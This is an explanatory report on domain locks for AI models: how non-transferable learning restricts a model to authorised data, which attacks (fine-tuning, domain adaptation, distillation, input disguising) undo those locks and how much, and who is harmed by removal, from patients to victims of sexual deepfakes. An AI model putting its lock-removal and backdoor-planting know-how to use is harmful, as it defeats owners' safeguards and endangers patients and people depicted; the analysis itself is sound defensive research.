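# Removing usage restrictions from AI models: harms, law, regulation and defences

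## What is a domain-locked model, and how is the lock built?

A domain-locked model is an AI model trained to work well on data from a domain its owner has authorised and badly on other data. A domain is a body of data with a common origin or style. Photographs and sketches are different domains, as are handwritten digits and house numbers, or images from two types of scanner. The lock is one kind of usage restriction, which is any limit an owner sets on what others may do with a model. Researchers began to publish methods for building such locks in 2021, and by 2024 others had published ways to undo them.

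Suppose a company trains a model to find tumours on chest scans and licenses it to one hospital, for use only on images from that hospital's scanners. The company is the owner and the hospital is the licensee. The archive that supplied the training scans under its own terms is a data licensor. The patients in those scans may have agreed to one use of their images but not another. Other patients, whose doctors use the model's output, bear the consequences when it is wrong. A medical regulator decides whether the hospital may use the model on patients at all. These parties' interests can easily conflict. If a clinic across town gets hold of a copy, for example, the lock protects the company's income by giving the clinic's patients bad readings.

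Owners may want a lock to keep competitors from exploiting a commercial model or to keep a model away from people it could hurt, according to *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2023). The paper's example of the second reason is a recommendation system trained on adults' data, which might suggest alcohol to teenagers if it worked equally well for them.

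### Four ways to restrict use

The company in the example could write a licence term that forbids use on other scanners. The model would still read any chest scan as well as it could, so enforcement would depend on the owner discovering a breach and on what a court would do about it.

The company could also control access by keeping the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) on its own servers. The hospital would send in scans and receive answers, so it would have query access but not weights access. The company can check who is asking and close an account, but it can infer little from a valid account about where an image came from. This protection no longer works if the weights leak.

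A refusal works inside the model. Developers of chatbots train them to decline certain requests, and the user sees that the system has declined.

A trained-in lock is also part of the weights, but the user of a typical domain lock sees no refusal. The model accepts the unauthorised scan and returns an unreliable label. The approach appeals to owners because the restriction is copied along with the model. The lock needs no server or network connection, so it can in principle cover a model that runs on the customer's own machines.

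An owner can use all of these together, but the domain lock addresses a gap that the older technical measures left open. Earlier work encrypted a model's parameters so that only someone with a secret key could run it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Non-Transferable Learning* that whoever holds the key can then apply the model to any data. They wanted to control what data a model works on as well as who runs it, and called this "applicability authorization".

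### Two meanings of "licensed data"

"Licensed data" can mean the data used to train a model or the data to which a customer may apply the model. Most commercial news about data licensing concerns training. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such arrangements: Adobe trains its Firefly image models on licensed content such as Adobe Stock, and on openly licensed and public-domain material; Shutterstock has a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with images, video, music and metadata; and Getty Images sells a generator trained on its own licensed collection.

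A domain lock enforces limits only on the data to which people apply the model. It does not affect whether the owner had the right to train on the archive's scans. If the archive had forbidden commercial training, the owner would breach that term whether or not the model was locked. The archive might still benefit indirectly, because it could supply scans on condition that the finished model processes only certain kinds of image, and the owner could use a lock to help keep that promise.

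The lock only approximates the contract, because a contract can name a hospital, while a lock depends on the statistical properties of the images. A clinic with the same make of scanner, set up in the same way, may get good readings without paying, and the licensed hospital may get bad ones if it buys a new scanner. Owners cannot easily correct this afterwards. *Authorize-on-Demand* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing locks require retraining the model for each new client or data source, which is expensive.

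### The training objective

An owner who wants to restrict a model to one domain needs a lock because ordinary training often produces a model that also works in other domains. In one experiment by Wang, Xu and colleagues, a network trained only on digits with coloured backgrounds also read 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly. After they locked it, it read only 11.7% correctly, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

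The family of methods that produces this effect is non-transferable learning, or NTL, after the title of their paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. Ordinary training of a classifier shows the model labelled examples and adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct label. NTL keeps that term for the authorised domain and subtracts a similar term for the unauthorised one. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the field, give a general form which, with A for the authorised domain and U for the unauthorised one, reads:

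L(θ) = mean over A of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) − λ × mean over U of ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input such as a scan, and y for its correct label. The model's output, f(x; θ), is a probability for each possible label. The loss ℓ measures how far that output is from y, and it may differ between the two terms. The positive weight λ reflects how much the owner values failure on U relative to success on A. Training searches for the θ that minimizes L.

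The training program draws a batch of labelled examples from each domain, computes the average loss on each batch, and subtracts λ times the unauthorised loss from the authorised loss. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the result, and repeats the process many thousands of times. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ gives more weight to lowering unauthorised accuracy, and so allows more damage to authorised accuracy (the share of correct answers inside the authorised domain). In the basic set-up, the two domains share one set of labels. For example, a tumour has the same label whichever scanner produced the image, but the two scanners' images look different, and the model has to learn to answer well or badly depending on that difference.

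### Why maximising error goes wrong

The minus sign causes a problem because it makes training increase the loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep pushing the probability down, from one in a hundred to one in a million and beyond, with no practical gain because the answer was already wrong.

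The size of the training steps makes the problem worse. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows this using the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each step. For each label, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw score is the predicted probability minus the true one. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the gradient for that label has a size of 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, the size is 0.99. In ordinary training this is useful, because the steps shrink as the model improves. When training is reversed, the steps grow as the model gets worse, and the process does not settle. The unauthorised term can also outweigh the authorised one, so that the lock ruins performance in the authorised domain.

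Wang, Xu and colleagues capped the subtracted term to deal with this. In the simplest version of their objective, they multiply the unauthorised loss by 0.1 and ignore any excess over 1.0, so training stops pushing the model towards error once the raw loss reaches 10. With cross-entropy, a loss of 10 means the model gives the correct label a probability of about one in 22,000. The cap prevents the loss from growing without limit, but it doesn't fix the awkward growth in step size below the cap.

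A cleaner solution is to replace "be as wrong as possible" with a definite target that the model can reach. Wang, Chi and colleagues give each unauthorised example a specific wrong label, the true label's number plus one, with the last class wrapping round to the first. The program then minimises an ordinary loss towards that wrong label, and the steps shrink as it gets there. Deng and colleagues, whose own aim was a fine-tuning lock (one that resists further training), propose two other targets:

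- *Inverse cross-entropy* minimises the negative logarithm of one minus the probability of the correct label. The gradient for the correct label equals that probability, so it fades to nothing as the probability does.
- *Divergence from uniform* pulls the output towards equal probabilities for every label. With ten classes, the pull vanishes when each stands at 0.1.

Inverse cross-entropy needs labels for the unauthorised data and suppresses only the task those labels describe. In an example from Deng and colleagues, an owner could block the classification of face images by race and leave other classifications intact. The uniform target needs no labels and suppresses every classification task on those images.

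The training target also affects what a user sees. A model trained towards uniform output looks unsure, which an attentive radiologist might notice, but one trained towards wrong labels can look certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues count confident wrong answers on unauthorised inputs among the safety problems of existing locks, which seems right in the hospital case. Wrong-label targets are also weak when there are few classes. If the only labels are "tumour" and "no tumour", a model that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because its answers can be reversed. Pure error maximisation has the same weakness, but the uniform target does not.

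Hong and colleagues' survey finds that methods with a definite target converge better than those that only maximise error. It also describes a variant that separates an image's content (which digit it shows) from its style (how the digit is drawn), then trains the model to rely on style alone for unauthorised data. Because style is almost unrelated to the correct label, the model's answers become useless without it being explicitly trained to give wrong ones.

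### Separating the internal features

A lock that acts only on the model's final answers may be easy to undo. Wang, Xu and colleagues divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing it, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. The subtracted loss might change only the classifier. The feature extractor would then still produce nearly the same numbers for scans from the two domains, and someone with access to the weights and a few labelled examples could repair the classifier and use the feature extractor as it is.

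They therefore add a measure of how far apart the two domains lie inside the network, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. To compute it, take two feature lists z and z′ and score their similarity as exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then:

MMD = mean similarity within A + mean similarity within U − 2 × mean similarity between A and U

If the two domains are thoroughly mixed, the terms cancel and the result is near zero. If each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other, the result approaches 2. The full objective multiplies the unauthorised loss by this distance:

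L = loss on A − min(β, α × loss on U × D), where D = min(β′, α′ × MMD)

In the experiments, the scaling factors α and α′ were both 0.1, and the caps β and β′ were both 1.0. Because the quantities for wrong answers and internal separation are multiplied, the program gains most by increasing both.

The argument for this design comes from information theory. NTL is meant to make a model's features carry as much information as possible about the domain an image came from, whereas researchers who want a model to work widely try to remove that information. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the features can reveal about the domain, and show that worse predictions on unauthorised data raise the bound. They add the MMD term because the loss term alone might raise the bound without changing the features.

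Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, adapted the method to text and removed the need for labels on unauthorised data. Their training teaches the task on authorised text, increases the MMD between the two domains, and adds a small auxiliary classifier that learns to tell from the features which domain a sentence belongs to. No term rewards wrong answers. They added the classifier because MMD alone may not clearly separate similar domains. They cite a known result that error on a new domain is at most the error on the old one plus a term for the distance between them plus a constant. Increasing the distance raises this upper limit but doesn't guarantee a higher error, which they acknowledge by calling the expected rise in error a hypothesis and testing it. In their experiments, the measured distance grew about tenfold, error on authorised text rose by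 roughly one percentage point, and the model became inaccurate on unauthorised text.

The paper also points out that an application with both regular users and paying members would need two models, one locked and one unlocked. Its solution is a secret key that restores the withheld performance, which makes the method closer to a key lock.

### When the unauthorised domain is unknown

The methods described so far require examples of the data to be locked out. The company in the hospital case might have scans from one rival make of machine, but probably not from all of them, and collecting and labelling examples of everything forbidden could go on indefinitely. Hong and colleagues call the harder setting, where the owner has only authorised data, "source-only" NTL. The usual approach is to use the authorised data to generate a substitute for the missing domain.

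Wang, Xu and colleagues make stand-ins for the unauthorised domain with a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. Once the generator can imitate the authorised images, they push its output away from the originals while requiring each image to keep its label. They do this at five distances and in four directions, so that the synthetic images lie on several sides of the authorised domain, and then run ordinary NTL with them as the unauthorised set. Other groups make their stand-ins more simply, by blurring, sharpening or recolouring real images to change the style but keep the content.

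Wang, Chi and colleagues consider every data distribution within a fixed statistical distance of the authorised one and train against the worst case among them, without generating any images. In practice, they give extra weight to certain authorised examples and pair them with wrong labels, using a scaling factor that shrinks towards zero when the worst case comes too close to the authorised data. They do not train against distant domains, reasoning that a model generalises badly to those anyway.

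All of these methods depend on a guess about which domains the lock needs to block. The lock will miss a real domain that the model handles well if none of the synthetic data resembles it. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a model on synthetic digits that, without a lock, correctly read 60.4% of plain handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to 10.7% when the handwritten digits were used to build the lock, but only to 39.2% when they weren't.

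### Authorisation by a hidden mark

The owner can also create the authorised domain artificially. In this version of NTL, the company's software adds a pattern to every scan it approves, too faint to affect the medical content, and the model works only on scans with the pattern. Wang, Xu and colleagues used a regular change to the red values of an image's pixels. The authorised training set contains the original images with the pattern. The unauthorised set contains the same images without it, plus synthetic neighbours both with and without it, so the model has to learn to work only on images that come from the original domain and carry the pattern.

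The obvious objection is that the mark could be forged. Wang, Xu and colleagues left an unforgeable mark to future work, and Wang, Chi and colleagues argue that the scheme fails once someone imitates the mark and puts it on unauthorised images. The original tests suggest this claim is partly too strong. On digits, accuracy on marked images from the wrong domain mostly stayed below 20%, though a model locked to digits with coloured backgrounds reached 42.7% and 32.2% on two other sets. The objection applies fully to images of the authorised kind that never went through the approved software, so a clinic with the same scanner and a copy of the mark would have a working model.

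The same paper also uses a hidden mark to prove ownership. The training is nearly the same as for the lock, but the roles are swapped, so the mark makes the model fail. A model built this way read 98.9% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly and 10.2% of marked ones, while a normally trained model scored 99.5% on both. An owner who suspects that a rival is selling a stolen copy can feed it marked images and use the drop in accuracy as evidence, but the mark doesn't prevent anyone from using the model. It is also technically a backdoor, and Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could plant one in the same way. In their abstract, they report resistance to six methods of watermark removal, but those tests covered only the ownership mark, not whether someone could restore a locked model's performance on unauthorised data.

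More recent work replaces the fixed mark with something like a set of credentials. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a system on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, in which the owner issues a separate digital token for each permitted domain. The customer switches domains by switching tokens, without retraining the model. They also add an extra output class meaning "unauthorised", so a scan that does not match its token should produce a warning instead of the wrong diagnosis that older locks produce. This is closer to a refusal and plainly better for the patient. The design does not try to prevent token theft, reverse engineering or replay of old credentials, which they treat as separate security problems.

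### Is anyone using domain locks?

None of the works discussed here documents a commercial product with a domain lock. The papers that introduce the methods justify them with hypothetical examples, such as a recommendation system closed to teenagers or an application with paying members. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed protection for image and video generators, sort what companies do into four groups: licensed training data, labels that record where content came from, creator controls and platform enforcement, and contracts that allocate risk. None of these groups includes domain locks, and the survey lists the shortage of proactive, model-level safeguards as a gap in the field. However, the survey doesn't cover diagnostic models or other classifiers, and a vendor could use a lock without announcing it.

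Hong and colleagues' benchmark covers nine collections of images, including digits, household objects, sketches and wildlife photographs, but no medical scans. On the harder collections, the locked models were often not good enough to sell. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs with drawings and other styles, the original NTL method cut accuracy even on the authorised domain, from 45.6% to 7.6%.

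## How well do domain locks hold when someone tries to remove them?

The broadest evidence comes from NTLBench, the benchmark that Hong and colleagues built for their 2025 survey. They trained models with five locking methods on nine image datasets, then tried to remove the locks with fifteen different attacks. Each method lost more than three-quarters of its effect to at least one attack.

Three of the four methods are familiar: the original NTL, H-NTL, which separates content from style, and SOPHON, the fine-tuning lock by Deng and colleagues. The fourth, CUTI-domain, expands the unauthorised set with artificial images that combine the unauthorised domain's content with the authorised domain's style. CUPI-domain is a later, similar method.

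### What a lock costs its owner

A lock lowers a model's accuracy in the authorised domain even before anyone attacks it. Across the nine collections, ordinary models averaged 83.0% accuracy in that domain. With a lock, the average fell to 79.0% for H-NTL, 76.9% for CUTI-domain, 76.3% for NTL, 74.4% for SOPHON and 69.6% for CUPI-domain. As intended, the locks also reduced average accuracy in the unauthorised domain, from 43.0% to between 10.4% and 18.1%.

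The averages hide how much the loss in authorised accuracy differs between easy and hard collections. On handwritten and printed digits, no method lost more than 2.6 points. CUPI-domain, which has the largest average loss, lost only about three points on average over seven of the collections. Nearly all its loss came from the other two. Its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 11.6% on Office-Home, a set of household objects in several styles, and from 45.6% to 0.8% on DomainNet. The original NTL kept 64.8% accuracy on Office-Home but hardly locked the model there, since unauthorised accuracy only fell from 36.9% to 32.4%.

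The DomainNet results also show that a lock isn't worth having when a model already does poorly outside its authorised domain. An ordinary model trained on one domain got only 9.9% right on the next, so a lock had little accuracy to remove. The five methods still lowered accuracy on the authorised domain by 12 to 45 points.

Domain locks can also make models less accurate on noisy images from the authorised domain, which these figures don't show because the benchmark measures authorised accuracy on clean images. In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) locked models to plain handwritten digits and then added random noise to the digits. At a moderate noise level, an unlocked model still identified 95.6% of them correctly, compared with 66.1% for the NTL model and 9.1% for the CUTI-domain model, which is no better than guessing. In a similar test on photographs,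 the locked models also became more confident as the noise increased, while an ordinary model became less confident. If a hospital's licensed scanner produces noisier images as it ages, a locked model could therefore give confident but wrong readings of them.

### How much of the lock is gone?

Hong and colleagues ran all their reported attacks on one pair of collections, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which both contain small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The attacker has the model's weights and an amount of data equal to 10% of the training set. An ordinary model trained on the authorised collection classifies 65.7% of the unauthorised images correctly, so completely removing the lock would restore that accuracy.

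Raw accuracy after an attack can mislead. A score of 63.7% sounds mediocre until one compares it with 65.7%. A more useful number is the share of the lock undone, which is the accuracy the attacker regained divided by the accuracy the lock had removed:

share undone = (accuracy after attack − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

H-NTL cut accuracy on the unauthorised domain from 65.7% to 9.9%, a drop of 55.8 points. The best attack using authorised data raised accuracy to 63.7%, recovering 53.8 points, or 96% of the drop. With NTL, accuracy also started at 9.9% but rose only to 44.3%, recovering 34.4 points, or 62% of the drop.

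The table gives the highest unauthorised accuracy that any attack reached against each lock, with the share undone in brackets.

| Lock | Before attack | Weights and authorised data | Weights and labelled unauthorised data | Weights and unlabelled unauthorised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% (62%) | 37.8% (50%) | 52.8% (77%) |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% (91%) | 15.9% (9%) | 63.8% (97%) |
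| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% (96%) | 53.3% (78%) | 42.1% (58%) |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% (86%) | 72.9% (118%) | 56.7% (78%) |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% (91%) | 58.4% (87%) | 43.6% (59%) |

### Weights and authorised data

The licensed hospital is in this position if it runs the model on its own machines, because it has the weights and produces authorised scans every day.

Ordinary fine-tuning on authorised data has very little effect on most of these locks. None of the four versions in the benchmark changed NTL's unauthorised accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest change was 13.3 points, for SOPHON. The overall result fits the earlier watermark-removal tests, in which the locks on NTL and CUTI-domain models held even when the attacker had 30% of the authorised data.

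Those tests, however, used methods designed for other purposes. In 2024 Hong, Shen and Liu published an attack aimed specifically at domain locks. They tested it and six existing attacks against NTL and CUTI-domain on five pairs of domains, using 10% of the authorised data. The existing attacks mostly failed, but by the formula above, the new one undid between 60% and 105% of the lock, depending on the pair. The survey later ran it on all five locks, and every figure in the table's authorised-data column comes from this attack. Authorised accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 3.8 points for four of the locks. For SOPHON it rose by 14.3 points, so the attacker ended up with a model that was better in both domains than the one the owner had supplied.

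H-NTL had the highest average accuracy on authorised data but held up worst against this attack. Its inventors had not tested it against removal. Four of the eleven works in the survey's summary table have no removal tests, and none has tests with both authorised and unauthorised data.

The 2024 attack also worked on models that accept only images carrying a hidden mark, though its results varied more. Where the lock held best, the attack raised accuracy on unauthorised images from 30.4% to 42.0%, compared with 71.9% for an unlocked model, so it recovered 28% of the accuracy the lock had removed. Where the lock held worst, the attack recovered 79%.

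An owner can also train a model to fail on images that carry a particular mark, so that the same failure in a stolen copy proves ownership. This protection held up poorly too. On one collection of computer-generated pictures, Hong, Shen and Liu raised an NTL model's accuracy on marked images from 16.3% to 85.3%, compared with 94.0% for an ordinary model. An owner testing that copy would see only a small drop in accuracy and would have trouble proving ownership.

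### Weights and labelled unauthorised data

Suppose the clinic across town obtains a copy of the model. The clinic has no scans from the licensed hospital, but it has years of its own scans, labelled with diagnoses.

SOPHON was designed to resist this kind of attacker, but it did worst. Its unauthorised accuracy rose from 24.8% to 72.9%, above the 65.7% an unlocked model would have reached. The share undone is 118% because the labelled examples both remove the lock and teach the model about the new domain. It is hard to say how much of the final accuracy came from the owner's model and how much from the clinic's own data. A comparison with a new model trained only on the same labelled images would help, but the benchmark's main results do not include one. If such a model did nearly as well, the clinic would have gained very little by stealing the locked one.

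NTL and CUTI-domain appear to hold up much better here, but the 9% in the table reflects the choice of attacks more than the strength of the lock. The benchmark tried only four basic kinds of fine-tuning in this category. The best attack on CUTI-domain reached only 15.9%, and it ruined the model by cutting authorised accuracy from 85.1% to 13.3%. However, someone with labelled images can always ignore the labels and use an attack that needs none, and the best of those undid 97% of CUTI-domain's lock.

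### Weights and unlabelled unauthorised data

Hong and colleagues think an attacker with unlabelled data is more realistic than one with labelled data, and they found no earlier tests of the unlabelled case. They tried existing methods whose legitimate purpose is to adapt a model to a new domain when the original training data is no longer available.

Results varied widely among the six methods. The most successful took NTL to 52.8% and CUTI-domain to 63.8%, the worst results for those two locks under any condition. Another never gained more than 2.5 points against any lock. Two others left the NTL and CUTI-domain models at around 9% or 10% in both domains, so the attacker would have ended up with a useless model.

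The table reports the best of six attempts, which the researchers could identify only because they had labels to score them with. An attacker without labels would have trouble telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 20% of the time. I would not rely on attackers lacking labels, because a few dozen labelled examples are enough to distinguish those two models, and a clinic with a radiologist can make them in an afternoon.

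Wang, Xu and colleagues, who invented NTL, wrote in 2021 that they believed such adaptation methods would be ineffective against source-only locks, which the owner builds without any examples of the unauthorised domain. The benchmark does not test that prediction directly, because each of its locks was trained with a known unauthorised domain. It does show that the prediction would have been wrong for locks of this kind, which are more common.

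### Attackers without data, or without the weights

Someone may have a copy of the model but no relevant data. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, in this situation. The lock had the useful side effect of interfering with copying. Several copies made with standard methods did no better than guessing, even in the authorised domain, because they learned the lock's misleading behaviour at the expense of useful behaviour.

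They then adapted the method to locked models, mainly to copy the authorised ability, but the copies also regained some of the withheld ability. In the tests where both domains shared the same classes, the copies' unauthorised accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 51.6%. The copy that reached 51.6% had an authorised accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 90.8% for the model it was copied from. An attacker with no data can therefore get a partly unlocked but noticeably worse model.

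In the opposite case, an attacker has data but can only query the model, so they would need a jailbreak, which gets around the lock by changing only the inputs. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that with 1% of the authorised data, accuracy on unauthorised data rose to 64.7% in the best case but only to 21.7% in a harder one.

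Hiding the weights alone is therefore not enough. In four of the six main comparisons, the query-access attack recovered more than the 2024 attack did with full access to the weights and the same 1% of authorised data. Even the 21.7% result means that a little over half of the lost accuracy came back, since the locked model started at 6.7% and Hong, Shen and Liu measured an unlocked model on the same pair of domains at 34.0%. This estimate is only approximate because it combines figures from two papers.

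The attack assumes that the service returns a score for every class, but Xiang and colleagues say it still works well when the attacker sees only the predicted label. Withholding the scores would therefore probably not stop it.

### How far the results carry

The benchmark shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, while a medical scan can have millions of pixels, and a tumour may occupy only a small part of it. The network under attack, VGG-13, is a 2014 design that sorts pictures into ten classes. We can't infer from these results on animals and vehicles how a lock on a medical imaging model would behave.

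The evidence is limited and mixed. Xiang and colleagues had less success removing locks when the two domains differed more and when the authorised images had the higher resolution. Both patterns would favour the owner of a medical model. But they also tested three other network designs, with results between 14.3% and 68.2%, so the weakness isn't limited to one old network. The locks also damaged the authorised domain most on the harder image collections, and an owner who weakens the lock to limit that damage leaves less for an attacker to undo.

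A customer who can use the model legitimately has authorised data by definition. The assumption that attackers hold such data is sometimes offered as a reason for optimism, but obtaining it is an obstacle only for outsiders such as thieves. In the hospital example, the hospital is therefore the attacker best placed to remove the company's lock. Xiang and colleagues make the same point about query access, noting that the people who hold both an account and suitable data are usually the licensed users themselves, though either can leak.

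A successful removal proves that a lock can fail under the conditions tested, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence because it may mean only that nobody has yet designed the right attack, as happened with NTL between 2021 and 2024. The same caution applies to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a newer paper on key locks. It reports that fine-tuning recovered up to 93.40% accuracy from models locked with earlier methods, while accuracy stayed near chance with the paper's own lock.

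## Who is harmed when a lock is removed?

Removing the lock from the hospital's model affects far more than the company that sold it. Counts and named cases document some of the harms, but only arguments support the others, including most of the commercial ones.

| Party | How removal can hurt them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Lost fees, broken promises to suppliers, blame for misuse | Mostly argued; no measured loss |
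| Paying licensees | Rivals use the same model free; the owner tightens its terms | Argued |
| Data licensors | New uses of the model bring them no new fee | Argued |
| People whose data someone processes without permission | A model classifies or imitates them against their wishes | Documented for photographs used to alter image generators |
| People affected by the outputs | Wrong answers that look credible | Documented for ordinary models on new equipment and at new hospitals |
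| People shown in generated images | Sexual images made without consent | Documented |
| The public | A dangerous ability becomes available | Argued, apart from sexual images |

### The owner, its customers and its suppliers

The owner's most direct loss is income. A clinic that runs an unlocked copy on its own scans no longer needs a licence for them. Shi and colleagues describe the same problem for image generators, whose developers spend heavily on computing, engineering and data and recover the money through licences and paid access. Someone who steals the model, or copies it by distillation, gets its commercial value without those costs.

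They give no figure for what any company has lost, which would be easy to overstate. Suppose ten clinics run unlocked copies of a model that costs $50,000 a year. The company has lost $500,000 only if all ten would have paid. If only three would have paid, the loss is $150,000, and the other seven got something the company could not have sold them at that price.

The company may also have made promises that depend on the lock. For example, the archive may have supplied its scans on condition that the finished model would read images only from certain hospitals. If a stranger removes the lock and uses the model elsewhere, a company that promised only to install a lock has kept its word, but one that promised nobody would use the model elsewhere has not. None of the researchers discussed so far documents a commercial product with a domain lock, so it is unsurprising that none describes a real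 dispute of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that the public holds developers responsible for misuse, though it concerns AI systems in general. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse images online, published a poll of 2,204 UK adults in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). In the poll, 82% wanted the government to require AI systems to be safe by design, and 78% agreed that companies should have to test for harms before release. People with these views may well blame the developer as well as the person who altered a model, but the published results don't cover that question.

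Paying customers can lose in two ways. A hospital may have bought a model to offer quicker readings than a nearby clinic, and it loses that advantage if the clinic gets an unlocked copy. The model's owner might also respond to unlocked copies by raising prices or no longer letting customers run the model on their own machines, and a hospital with a poor network connection could then lose the service. Both harms follow from ordinary commercial incentives, but there is no documented case of either.

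The archive loses money if it could have charged separately for each use of its scans. It might have licensed them for a model that serves one hospital, expecting to sell a second licence when the company expanded. Unlocked copies can be used beyond that hospital without the archive being paid again. The loss can be greater with image generators, because their output may compete with the licensor's own pictures, whereas nobody would buy a tumour classifier's label in place of a scan. Shi and colleagues include near-copies and imitations of a style among the outputs that could reduce the market value of the originals.

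Some risks to data licensors come from access to the weights, whether or not the lock still works. Certain image generators store details of their training pictures in compressed internal codes. According to Shi and colleagues, an attacker may be able to use these codes to work out whether a particular picture was in the training set, or to recover some of its protected features. A domain lock therefore does little to protect an archive from such leaks.

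### People whose data the model processes

Someone who never agreed to have a model analyse their picture can suffer more from a correct answer than from a wrong one. One use that Deng and colleagues propose for their fine-tuning lock is to stop a model from classifying faces by race. If someone defeats the lock and a landlord uses the model to screen applicants, the landlord can discriminate against those whose race it identifies correctly. A wrong answer may hurt an applicant too, but better accuracy doesn't help someone who objected to being classified at all. Accuracy benchmarks therefore can't measure this harm.

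The clearest evidence that people's pictures are used against their wishes comes from image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) analysed the metadata of model variants on two popular public repositories. These variants are general image generators that someone has fine-tuned for a narrower purpose. The study found almost 35,000 variants made to depict identifiable people, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many were apparently intended to produce intimate images. Making a variant takes only a small set of photographs and a consumer-grade computer.

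Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads per variant. Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm, because one person can download many variants and never use them, but they show that demand extends far beyond the people who make the variants.

Such a variant removes a lock if the developer had trained the original generator to avoid sexual images of real people, because it restores behaviour that the training was meant to prevent. If the generator had no such restriction, the variant only adds a new person's likeness.

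### Wrong answers that look right

Patients at the clinic across town face a different danger, because the unlocked model may be wrong about them. The table counts these errors using Hong and colleagues' benchmark results for H-NTL, the least effective lock against an attacker with authorised data.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model, authorised data | 87.2% | 128 |
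| Locked model, unauthorised data | 9.9% | 901 |
| After lock removal, unauthorised data | 63.7% | 363 |
| Never locked, unauthorised data | 65.7% | 343 |

The cases are small pictures of animals and vehicles, so the numbers illustrate the reasoning but do not predict how often a medical model would fail.

Removing the lock cuts the errors from 901 to 363, but this may not benefit the clinic's patients, because an error hurts a patient only if someone acts on it. The locked model is wrong nine times in ten, so a radiologist who compares a few of its answers with their own will stop using it. The unlocked model is right often enough that the radiologist might keep using it, even though it is still wrong in more than a third of cases.

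Suppose the clinic gives up on the locked model after 20 cases, having received about 18 wrong answers. If it then uses the unlocked model for all 1,000 cases, it receives 363. At its 90.1% error rate, the locked model would produce more wrong answers than that only if the clinic used it for more than about 403 cases.

A clinic could use a locked model for that long if nobody checked its answers. The risk is greater when its answers sound confident, and greater still when there are only two possible labels. If "tumour" and "no tumour" are equally common, guessing is right about half the time, so a locked model would be harder to recognise than in the benchmark, which has ten labels.

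The comparison also depends on what the clinic would do without the model. If a radiologist currently makes 100 errors per 1,000 scans, replacing the radiologist with the unlocked model makes care much worse. If nobody reads the scans, 637 correct answers might be worth having, provided someone follows up each result before treatment.

Lock removal itself causes few of the 363 errors. An ordinary model that was never locked makes 118 errors per 1,000 on authorised data and 343 on unauthorised data. So 118 of the 363 would occur even on familiar data, another 225 come from the change of data, and only the remaining 20 come from the lock and its incomplete removal. The clinic would get nearly as many wrong answers from a model it had bought legally without a lock, so removal is dangerous mainly because it makes an unsuitable use look reasonable.

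Medical models without locks have lost accuracy in the same way. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues tested a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist (*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, 2018). The system got 5.5% of its recommendations wrong on scans from the type of machine used in training, and 46.6% wrong on scans from a second type. They then retrained the tissue-identifying part of the system on labelled scans from the second type, and the error rate on those scans fell to 3.4%.

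A change of hospital can also be enough. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American hospital systems. It ranked a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 81.5% of the time on X-rays from a third. They also found that a network could tell which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the other, so a model could improve its results by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

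In the hospital example, the company would have tested its model on the licensed hospital's scanner. Removing the lock lets the clinic run the model on a scanner for which nobody has measured the error rate. The eye-scan study suggests that the clinic would first need to collect labelled scans from its own machine, retrain the model on them if necessary, and test the result.

### Sexual images of real people

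The best-documented harm from altered models comes from image generators that people have fine-tuned to produce sexual images of real adults and children. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF reports finding 202 such models on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or child sports celebrities.

One of the victims is a woman the IWF calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight and recorded the abuse. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on the old images and shared those models for free. The IWF thinks many more altered models exist than its analysts can see, because offenders also keep them offline or exchange them over encrypted networks.

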